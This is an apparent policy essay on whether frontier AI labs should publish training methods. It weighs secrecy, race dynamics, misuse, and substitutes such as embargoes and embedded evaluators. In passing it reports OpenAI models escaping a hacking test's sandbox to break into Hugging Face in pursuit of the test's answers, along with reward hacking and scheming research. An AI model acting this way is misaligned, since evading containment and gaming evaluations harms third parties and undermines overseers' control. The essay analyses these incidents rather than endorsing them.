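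These figures suggest that secrets last for months rather than years. But they measure the time gap between finished models, and a single secret can last for a much shorter or longer time.

A method can stay secret for less time than a rival lags behind, because a rival that learns the method still has to use it. Epoch AI's essay assumes that a new training run takes three months, which would leave DeepSeek about one month after o1's launch to work out what OpenAI had done. DeepSeek had probably worked out most of it already. It had published GRPO before o1 came out, and part of the method was never secret. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2024 every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute, which means letting a model do more calculation before it answers. A lag also includes every other disadvantage a lab has.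 A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power would trail even if it knew all of the rival's methods.

The lag can be longer than a count from the release date suggests, because the developer already had the methods before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. R1 also didn't fully match o1 at first. On a scale that compares models with the best result of the period, it started 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's preview. By the same measure, open models have caught up faster since then. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six.

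Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

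A rival can also match a model by training on its outputs, without learning how its developer trained it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and according to Epoch AI's essay, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to another model.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that we only hear about the secrets that get out. OpenAI announced o1 and described roughly what it did, so others knew what to look for. Nobody outside a lab would know to look for a pretraining trick that the lab never mentioned. IBM, for example, kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about 15 years.

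The claim that secrets leak is fairly well supported for announced breakthroughs and untested for the rest. Whether withholding mostly shuts out honest outsiders is a separate question. Leaks through hiring help whoever can afford to hire, and a safety researcher at a university or at AISI can't hire an engineer away from Anthropic to learn about its training environments. But outsiders did learn how to train a reasoning model, because DeepSeek caught up and published its method. If DeepSeek had also kept the method secret, competitors would have had it and the public would not, which is the situation critics of secrecy describe.

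### Careless rivals read papers too

Anthropic said in its 2023 statement that it generally doesn't publish capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined capability research as anything that makes AI better at tasks in general, including ways to make language models more efficient or to improve reinforcement learning algorithms, so GRPO would count. The company feared that fast progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust.

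Anthropic wrote this when it had just started deploying Claude. It now earns tens of billions of dollars a year from the model, so the same policy protects a large business, and outsiders can't tell how much of its secrecy still comes from concern about safety.

Wasil and colleagues argue that publishing methods to everyone disproportionately helps incautious developers. In their view, even if 90% of the groups trying to build very advanced AI are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. They draw on the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when many groups can each act alone, the outcome depends on whichever is most willing to act.

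Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from the number of competitors. If enough teams are close to the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each team has a 10% chance of doing so, for example, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three teams (1 − 0.9³) and 88% with 20.

Publishing methods is most dangerous when a careless developer has plenty of computing power but weak methods. The safety index's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored lower on Epoch's capability index, and an Epoch essay suggests that the model may have been inefficient for its size. Some methods, including the transformer, save more computing power as training runs get larger. A paper on using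 computing power more efficiently could help such a company more than it would help a well-meaning start-up with few chips.

Wasil and colleagues concede that their argument for restricting information depends on the leading labs being relatively responsible. If they aren't, keeping knowledge in a few hands could be undesirable.

### Would careless developers adopt safer methods?

The argument about cheap safety methods is compatible with Anthropic's policy of withholding capability research and publishing much of its safety research. Its 2023 statement separates capability research from "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with AI feedback based on a written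 list of principles.

A careless developer has a commercial reason to adopt methods like these, since customers want a model that does what they ask. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers often debate whether reinforcement learning from human feedback "really" was safety research, because it also makes money. Anthropic thinks it was. But the more a safety method improves the product, the more publishing it also speeds up the developers who copy it.

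Evidence that developers respond to published safety work is limited but encouraging. The makers of Avalon-M1 cited Anthropic's finding on reward hacking and fixed hundreds of faults in their own training environments. Inoculation prompting would only require a developer to add a sentence or two to its training prompts. But DeepSeek launched R1 without extensive safety training, even though other labs had published methods for it. Access to a method doesn't help if a developer won't spend time on it, and some safety measures could be far more demanding. Bostrom considered a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which no careless developer would choose.

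Copying can also spread flaws. Bostrom warned that developers who share algorithms and code may also share a flaw in how they control their systems. If every lab relied on inoculation prompting and the AISI team's doubts about it turned out to be right, they would all have the same gap in their defences.

### Weighing one secret

Suppose a careful lab finds a method worth six months of ordinary progress, and a careless rival is 12 months of ordinary progress from a dangerous model. If the lab publishes the method and the rival can use it at once, the rival reaches that model in six months. If the lab withholds the method, the rival rediscovers it in four months.

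Withholding then delays the rival by four months at most. The delay is the full four months only if the rival has to stop its other work to search for the method. If the rival keeps improving its models while it searches, it has eight months of progress left when it finds the method. The method saves it six of those, so it reaches the dangerous model two months later, after six months in total, just as it would have with publication. The table shows how the delay changes with the time the rival needs.

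| Time to rediscover the method | Delay if the rival drops other work to search | Delay if it searches alongside other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | none |
| 4 months | 4 months | none |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The delay never exceeds six months, because the rival could make the same progress without the method in that time.

Suppose, as in the earlier example about outside researchers, that 130 safety researchers can work without the method and another 20 need it. If the lab publishes, all 150 can work for the six months before the dangerous model arrives, a total of 900 researcher-months. If the lab withholds the method, suppose the rival finds it after four months and it then becomes public. The total is 1,420 researcher-months if withholding delays the dangerous model by four months, and 820 if it causes no delay. Withholding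 therefore allows more safety work than publishing if it delays the model by more than about two weeks.

That result depends on how many researchers need the method and whether the rival publishes what it finds. If 60 of the 150 need it and the rival also keeps it secret, withholding has to delay the rival by the full four months to match the safety work done under publication. Counting researchers also treats their work as interchangeable, though 20 who can study the real training method may find a problem that the other 130 can't.

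The careful lab's own lead matters as well. Bostrom imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build after the rest of an AI system is finished. Suppose the careful lab is eight months ahead, and six of those months come from the method. If it publishes, it can pause for only two months before the rival passes it. If it withholds, it can pause for four months when the rival searches for the method alongside its other work, and for six when the rival drops everything else to search. Only the six-month pause is long enough to build the safety measure. The lab also has to use its lead to pause, and the leading labs have been weakening their promises to do so.

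If a careless rival is three months ahead but doesn't have the method, a careful lab can overtake it by keeping the method secret. But a rival that is ahead may well have found the method already. Withholding it then doesn't delay the rival, and harms only the outside researchers who could have studied the method and any careful labs that don't yet have it. A lab can rarely be sure which situation it is in, because its rivals keep their methods secret too.

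## What does publication cost in speed, competition and misuse?

A lab that publishes a method can't control who uses it. The paper may help a safety researcher find a flaw, but it may also help a rival train a stronger model or a criminal run a better scam. Critics object that openness speeds up AI, takes away the leading lab's room to be careful, and helps people who want to do harm. The strength of each objection depends on what the lab publishes, because a training recipe, a test result and model weights are useful to different people.

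### Speed

Bostrom thought that a lab that voluntarily became more open would probably speed up AI progress, especially if it shared theory or better ways of building systems. Once someone has found an algorithm, others can use it at almost no extra cost. He wasn't certain, because in some economic models free research crowds out a larger amount of commercial research and slows progress.

Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, but it also brings the benefits of AI sooner, and very capable AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI early. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care mostly about whether it arrives safely. Bostrom expected a little more openness to change the pace only modestly,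 so he gave speed little weight in either case.

That expectation fit the conditions of 2017, when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Frontier labs now withhold most of their methods, so publishing them would be a much bigger change than Bostrom had in mind. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a computer terminal, might also shorten the time between reading a paper and using its methods.

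In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can reproduce published results. They gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they asked the agent to reproduce one result chosen in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, within a fixed budget of computing time. A separate model checked the logs so that an agent got no credit for copying the number from the paper. The agents' success depended on what the papers' authors had released.

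| Released with the paper | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code, only public data | Write the method from its description | 15% |

A lab that describes a method but keeps its code private gives other developers' agents much less to work with than a lab that releases everything. Even with everything, the agents failed to reproduce most papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long replication effort in which people did better, reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though the papers and time limits were different.

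These figures probably understate what a frontier lab's agents could do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested no agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The agents they tested also rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average, and the most common mistake was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Stronger agents made the most common mistakes less often.

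Older tests are of limited use because agents improve quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in an early 2025 test of replicating machine-learning papers scored 27%, against 41% for people, and no later results for that test have been found. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the top result on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning contests, rose from 17% to 64%. Agents still struggle with longer work. On a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best agents finished 20.

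Nobody has measured whether publishing methods speeds up AI research more now that agents do part of it, so any answer is an inference. Agents could increase the effect by letting labs test more published ideas. If a lab tests ten a month and one in 20 proves useful, it gains one useful idea every two months. If agents let it test 100 a month, it gains five a month. But agents that search for new methods would also help the lab find those ideas itself, which would make the papers matter less. Testing an idea at frontier scale also takes far more computing power than the small experiments in *RECLAIM*, where the budget never exceeded 96 hours on one high-end chip.

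It also matters who has the best agents. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. If the larger group is right, a frontier lab could use a published idea before academics had finished studying its risks. Bostrom's low weight on speed still looks reasonable for a short description of a method, but it's harder to defend for a full recipe with working code.

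### Is the extra speed worth it?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who then led the Alignment Research Center, accepted that sharing such information could speed up AI but argued that it would still reduce risk. His argument covers tests, their results, and details of how to build agents where those are hard to separate from the results, but not training methods.

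Christiano's main reason for sharing information about AI capabilities was that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A developer that thinks its model is weak will protect it poorly against theft, or will assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also seem to respond to what AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

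He thought the cost was small partly because the people advancing AI already had a sense of what models could do, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff, which a test result doesn't supply. People also discover some ideas without anyone announcing them. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that it could reason step by step.

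Christiano also thought that going faster in 2023 would slow progress later, because companies would already have made the easy gains. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, the world would get about half a day back later. He valued a later day at roughly twice a day in 2023, because researchers and governments would be working harder on the problem by then. On these guesses, the time regained only just makes up for the day lost. He was sympathetic to estimates that between 0 and 0.9 of a day would come back, which at the same relative value would be worth between 0 and 1.8 days in 2023.

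This reasoning gives less support to publishing training methods in 2026. Christiano thought it applied more strongly to agents than to making language models more efficient, because companies had invested heavily in larger models and might have neglected agents. The later period when he wanted more time may also have arrived. Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its research, and labs are proposing limits on training, so a speed-up now probably shortens the period he considered most valuable.

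One of Christiano's premises has also failed. He thought agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. According to OpenAI (2026), several of its models were taking a test of hacking skill in a closed environment in July 2026 when they found an unknown flaw in the surrounding software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says they were after the test's solutions, while METR, the testing group that grew out of Christiano's organisation, later concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Christiano had been describing agents that take steps a person would approve of and need no measurable goals, but labs have since relied heavily on rewards for measurable results.

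Most safety specialists seem to have shared his view of measurement. In September 2023 a program officer at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, asked 47 senior people in the field about a plan to pay for better tests of what AI agents can do in the real world. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven of the 30 said they felt torn at first.

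The survey is weaker evidence than it looks from those numbers. The program officer chose the 47 people, although she tried to include different schools of thought, and 17 didn't answer. She is also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and she ruled out grants to the testing team at his organisation. One critic pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field, that the replies weren't anonymous and that her request began with "I want to launch". The critic thought someone independent should have run the survey.

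Some respondents had doubts that the totals don't show. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he had no idea. He thought there was a good chance tests would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do when they revealed a dangerous ability. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but that a $5 million run to train frontier models on many games would be bad, because it would advance the abilities it was supposed to measure.

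Neither Christiano nor the survey asked whether labs should publish their training methods. One reader of his post concluded that it is good to share test results and ways of getting more out of an existing model, but not techniques for training the underlying model. Christiano's reasons for expecting sharing to do little harm are also weaker for methods, because an experienced developer learns little from a rival's test scores but could learn a lot from how the rival trains its models.

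### Competition

Bostrom worried more that openness would shrink the leading developer's lead. In his example, the leader stops for six months to build a final safety measure, which might have to wait until the end because it depends on the details of the finished system. With more groups close behind, a less careful team could overtake the leader during that pause. A team that lost the lead might also lose its influence over what happened next.

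Making a system safer may also make it worse at its job, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew tenfold a year, a lab with such a system would need a two-year lead to keep level with an unsafe rival. With a four-month lead, it could accept a system about 2.2 times slower. If publishing its methods cut that lead to two months, it could accept one only about 1.5 times slower.

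Bostrom thought a leader might have to make this sacrifice only until someone found a more efficient way to make AI safe, or until countries agreed to block the launch of unsafe versions. A large coalition with far more computing power than anyone else could probably hold out that long, but one company among several equals could not.

Bostrom also explained why openness lets small groups compete. In his model, each researcher finds key ideas at a rate r per year, so a team of n researchers working for y years has a probability of 1 − e^(−rny) of finding any particular idea. Its probability of finding all k ideas it needs is that number raised to the power k. If r × y is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a particular idea and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If AI requires three ideas and nobody shares, the team has a 25% chance of finding them all and the lone researcher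 less than 0.1%, so the team is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three ideas are already public, the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how publication can multiply the number of serious contenders.

The reply to the crowding argument is that competitors need computing power as well as ideas. In 2017, Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed. By 2026, according to Konwinski, a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, so a small group couldn't build one even if it read every lab's papers. Publication would mainly strengthen companies and governments that already have large data centres. That limits the number of new competitors, but the few that publication helps would be the most able to overtake a lab that paused.

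Defenders of publication can also answer that secrecy gives the leader little extra time, since secrets seem to last months rather than years, and that labs could pause together instead of relying on a lead. But a pause much longer than the roughly six weeks Anthropic has planned would probably need cooperation, and labs lack the means for it. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that more than 1,250 AI researchers signed a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that the world has no technical or governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Until those tools exist, a lead of a few months may be the only room a careful lab has to slow down.

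Bostrom acknowledged that a closer race also has a benefit, because it makes one small group less likely to end up controlling advanced AI and keeping the gains. But he feared that many independent powers would struggle to cooperate. If some future technology, such as a microbe that is easy to engineer and very hard to stop, made attack much easier than defence, the chance that somebody would use it would grow with the number of groups that had it. He judged the political effects of closer competition to be bad overall for humanity's long-term survival. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might disagree, because a closer race makes it more likely that everyone gets at least some share of the gains.

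Some also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, pointing out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with us. Openness could also make the systems too alike to check one another, since labs that share methods may build systems with the same flaws.

Whether a shared flaw is worse than several separate ones depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose five labs each use their own secret method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one lab has a flawed system is 41%, but the chance that all five do is only one in 100,000. If all five use the same published method, there is a 10% chance that every system is flawed and a 90% chance that none is. Sharing is safer if one flawed system is enough to cause a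 disaster, but far more dangerous if four sound systems could have contained the fifth. Publishing the method also lets outsiders examine it, which should lower the 10%.

Bostrom tentatively judged openness about science and code to be harmful in the long term. In the near term, he thought almost any openness was good because useful technology would spread faster. However, he thought that publishing algorithms and code closer to the arrival of very advanced AI could make it impossible to win the race to build it while using any safety measure that slows development or reduces performance. He weighed this risk against the importance of outside researchers' work, but thought labs should seek their help without disclosing too much sensitive information.

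### Publish now and stop later?

Because this objection concerns the last stage of the race, Bostrom considered whether labs could publish early on and become secretive later. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a lab publishes today would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. Publishing would do the eventual leader very little harm, and everyone would benefit from openness in the meantime.

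A plan that lets a lab stop publishing at the critical moment gives up one of the main reasons for being open. A commitment to share advanced AI would calm rivals only if they believed it, and under this plan the lab has made no such commitment. OpenAI has shown how easily a lab can change course. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that it had openness "built into its brand identity", but by 2026 its system cards contained only a page or two on how it trained its models.

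A binding promise to keep publishing would build trust in a lab, but it would also force the lab to publish at the stage when Bostrom thought publishing was most dangerous. The timing plan avoids that danger only because it doesn't include such a promise. Bostrom also noted that if opening up is easier than closing down, a lab that starts out open gives up an option that a secretive lab keeps.

The plan also requires a lab to know when the last stage has begun. If secrets last a few months, a method published today will make almost no difference to who leads in three years, but it could remove much of the leader's advantage if the critical systems are less than a year away. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits or delays in late 2026, which suggests they think the last stage has begun or soon will. They may be wrong, and they also have a commercial reason to prefer secrecy.

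### Misuse

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Some critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually tell its maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details, which tends to make everyone safer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research has the same effect.

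Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". It matters little to attackers who would have found the idea anyway or who can't use it. They reject the common defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same reasoning counts against the claim that a lab may as well publish because its rivals will catch up within months.

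Defenders gain if the paper tells them something new, if it brings more people to work on a remedy, and if a good remedy exists and can spread easily. Software flaws fit these conditions well. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically.

In some other fields, publication does less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because centrifuge plans help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbour defend against one.

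Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to the locks than to software, because AI systems can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Technology that detects fakes has limits. Researchers at the University of Washington filtered the output of Grover, their fake-news generator, through their own detector. The articles that passed were harder to catch unless the researchers trained the detector on many more of them. A detector for telephone calls might also have to listen to everybody's conversations.

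Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that defenders needed the papers as much as attackers did, because the defender is often a large technology company that employs many AI researchers and would probably have made the discovery itself. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases where research could be misused. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and wanted readers to treat their analysis as only one part of a decision.

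Under their framework, the misuse objection is weaker for methods than for weights. A description of a new idea mostly helps skilled groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed it. Code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A paper on GRPO is of almost no use to a scammer, who would also need a model, a set of tasks and a lot of computing power. R1's weights give the same scammer a working system. Governments and companies with plenty of chips are the most likely to misuse a training method.

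AI agents that can reproduce papers could widen the Goldilocks zone at the lower end by letting less skilled attackers apply the methods. Results from *RECLAIM* suggest that this is already happening for small experiments when the code is public, but much less so when it isn't. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar concern about research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It accepts that wide access to capable agents may speed up work on countermeasures and that restrictions concentrate power, but argues that for some dangers, such as biological ones, the balance may not favour openness.

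Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also covers people who cause harm by accident. The comparison with software is fairer when accidental harm comes from a defect in the technology, because defenders can repair the defect, which is easier than changing how society works. A paper describing a training method that teaches models to cheat could help careless developers copy the method, but it could also help others find out why it goes wrong.

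Defenders of openness also point out that hiding research doesn't stop people from looking for weaknesses. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues from experience in computer security that products become more robust when outside researchers can study them, and that ignoring those researchers doesn't make them go away. It reports that AI developers have targeted some researchers for their work. But this argument supports letting outsiders study AI systems, which doesn't always require a lab to publish its training methods.

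Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack supports the case for openness in one respect. Its analysts wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The analysts then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

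Commentators disagreed about the case. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, says that legitimate defenders are at a disadvantage when they are restricted but attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thinks companies should control who gets which abilities instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders.

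This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but weak evidence about the effects of publishing methods. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards, not from anyone who had copied a published technique. Hugging Face needed a working model within hours, and a paper explaining how to train one would not have helped.

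## Can the benefits be had without publishing to everyone?

Most of the drawbacks of publishing a method arise because it reaches every developer at once, including careless ones. A lab could limit these drawbacks by choosing what it discloses, when, and to whom. Krakovna (2016) argued for such a compromise in *Clopen AI* because she thought complete secrecy and complete openness both "seem really bad".

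Krakovna would share papers and data more freely than code, since other developers find it hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. She also suggested that developers publish a system's objective function, which defines what training aims for, but withhold the optimisation code that does the training. Outsiders could then judge the goal without learning how to reach it. In today's models, the nearest equivalent of the objective function is the reward, which labs guard closely. The GRPO training algorithm is public, for example, but Anthropic keeps its training environments private. The part Krakovna thought safest to share is probably now among the most useful to rivals.

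Labs have since tried five partial substitutes for publishing their methods. They can publish only what they learn about safety, publish everything after a delay, let chosen outsiders test a system (structured access), bring outside assessors into the company (embedded evaluators), or announce their progress without explaining how they made it. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each claimed benefit each substitute keeps, compared with publishing the full method promptly.

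| Substitute | Outside safety research | Scrutiny | Less suspicion between rivals | No advantage to careless labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings only | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Publication after a delay | Much, but late | Some | Little | Some |
| Structured access | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Embedded evaluators | Little | Much, by few people | Some | Little |
| Progress without methods | Little | Little | Some | Little |

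Of the alternatives to full publication, disclosing only progress keeps the fewest benefits. OpenAI's perplexity figures prompted Microsoft and Anthropic to publish their own, so sharing scores may ease suspicion once labs can compare and verify them. But with only a score, safety researchers have nothing to experiment on and critics have no method to examine. A careless lab also learns nothing about safety from other labs' scores, and it can read them while hiding its own.

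### Safety findings without the methods

Bostrom approved of openness about safety techniques as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Whether a lab can meet that condition depends on the finding. Findings about a model's behaviour are easy to separate from the methods used to build it. For example, OpenAI can report how often a model conceals its mistakes without describing the model's architecture.

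Findings about causes are harder to separate from the details of training. Other developers could act on Anthropic's warning about reward hacking, but the AISI team could not fully check it without the company's environments. Readers can't understand the AISI team's observation about the KL penalty without knowing the training setting it concerns.

Sometimes a safety technique is also a capability method. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a trainee safety researcher, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots profitable enough to pay for more capability research. Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity could also show developers how to make it more efficient. The essay suggests that much safety research may be hard to classify for this reason. The cases in the earlier sections point to a narrower problem, which is that outsiders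 often can't test or extend a safety finding without its method, even though a lab can usually state the finding without it. Publishing only safety work therefore preserves some outside research and scrutiny.

Labs also hold back some safety findings, and the essay lists commercial reasons why they might. A company may want customers to think of it as the only safe lab, or want a head start when regulation tightens. Publishing a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use would invite people to ask why it isn't using it. Disclosing a problem it hasn't solved also looks bad.

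The essay suggests that most unpublished work probably has a duller explanation. Papers take time to write, and engineers often see their improvements as too small to publish. Some secrecy is also sensible, since instructions for defeating a released model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. Another worry is that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI may learn to misbehave.

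Evidence on how much safety research AI companies publish comes mostly from current and former staff, who disagree. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said it published most of its research on threats to humanity's survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work focused on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to the gravest risks. Gao conceded that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure. Anthropic researchers told one essayist that they were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort it would take.

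These accounts can't show what share of their safety research the labs withhold, and neither can a count of their published papers, because outsiders don't know how many studies a lab completes. The essay cites interviews from another industry, self-driving cars, in which Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that people saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than something to share for the public good. That knowledge is more valuable because the companies have to satisfy regulators before they can sell rides. If governments impose similar rules on AI, labs could gain more from keeping safety methods to themselves.

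Labs can also share safety information among themselves. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. According to the essay, the agreement doesn't appear to cover remedies. It also leaves out DeepSeek and xAI, which got failing grades for safety, so an easy fix such as inoculation prompting would reach them only if it were made public. They might not use it, which is why the table gives safety-only publication "some" in the last column. Safety findings do little to reduce suspicion, because a rival that fears being left behind wants to know about capabilities.

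### Publication after a delay

Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several colleagues before publishing, according to the essay's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. A review designed to protect methods can therefore also delay unflattering safety results.

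An embargo protects a lab's lead only until its strongest rivals find the method themselves. If they need four months, the last two months of a six-month embargo only keep the method from academics, safety institutes and slower developers. A two-month embargo would give the strongest rivals the method two months early. The best length is about as long as those rivals need, which the lab can't observe.

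Delaying publication by six months preserves much of the benefit to outside researchers, who eventually get everything they need. It does more harm to scrutiny, because critics end up studying outdated systems. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a critic who waited six months would have been studying a version about two updates old. Rivals also learn only where the lab stood six months ago, which does little to reassure them. The careful lab keeps some influence over which methods outsiders study, and its researchers can still look forward to publishing.

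As the race tightens, a lab would have to lengthen its embargo to protect the same lead. The policy would then become Bostrom's plan to publish early and stop later, and it would be just as hard to know when the last stage has begun.

### Structured access

OpenAI says it has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before launching GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could include in the public one.

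Structured access could fill some of the gaps that limited outside research on reward hacking. Anthropic could let the AISI team run its experiment on Claude in the real training environments, on Anthropic's computers, without letting the team copy anything. Outside research, which now relies heavily on DeepSeek's methods, would then draw more on careful labs' systems. But this would help only the researchers Anthropic chose, and careless developers would learn only what those researchers published.

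Testing a finished model also misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, adds that a model can do serious harm inside a company before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Structured access also does little to reduce suspicion, since outside testers mainly report on dangers and the lab often controls what they can say about its progress.

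### The commitments of September 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside the lab, where they can follow training, read internal records and question staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside their labs to report incidents and track safety practices, and said Anthropic would do so regardless of what others did. According to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly afterwards that his company would do the same.

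Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents giving outside evaluators access to internal information as an alternative to publishing it. The company says it can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and in October Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

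OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will look for evidence that training rewarded models for working against their developers, and METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The fourth organisation, Transluce, is also an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

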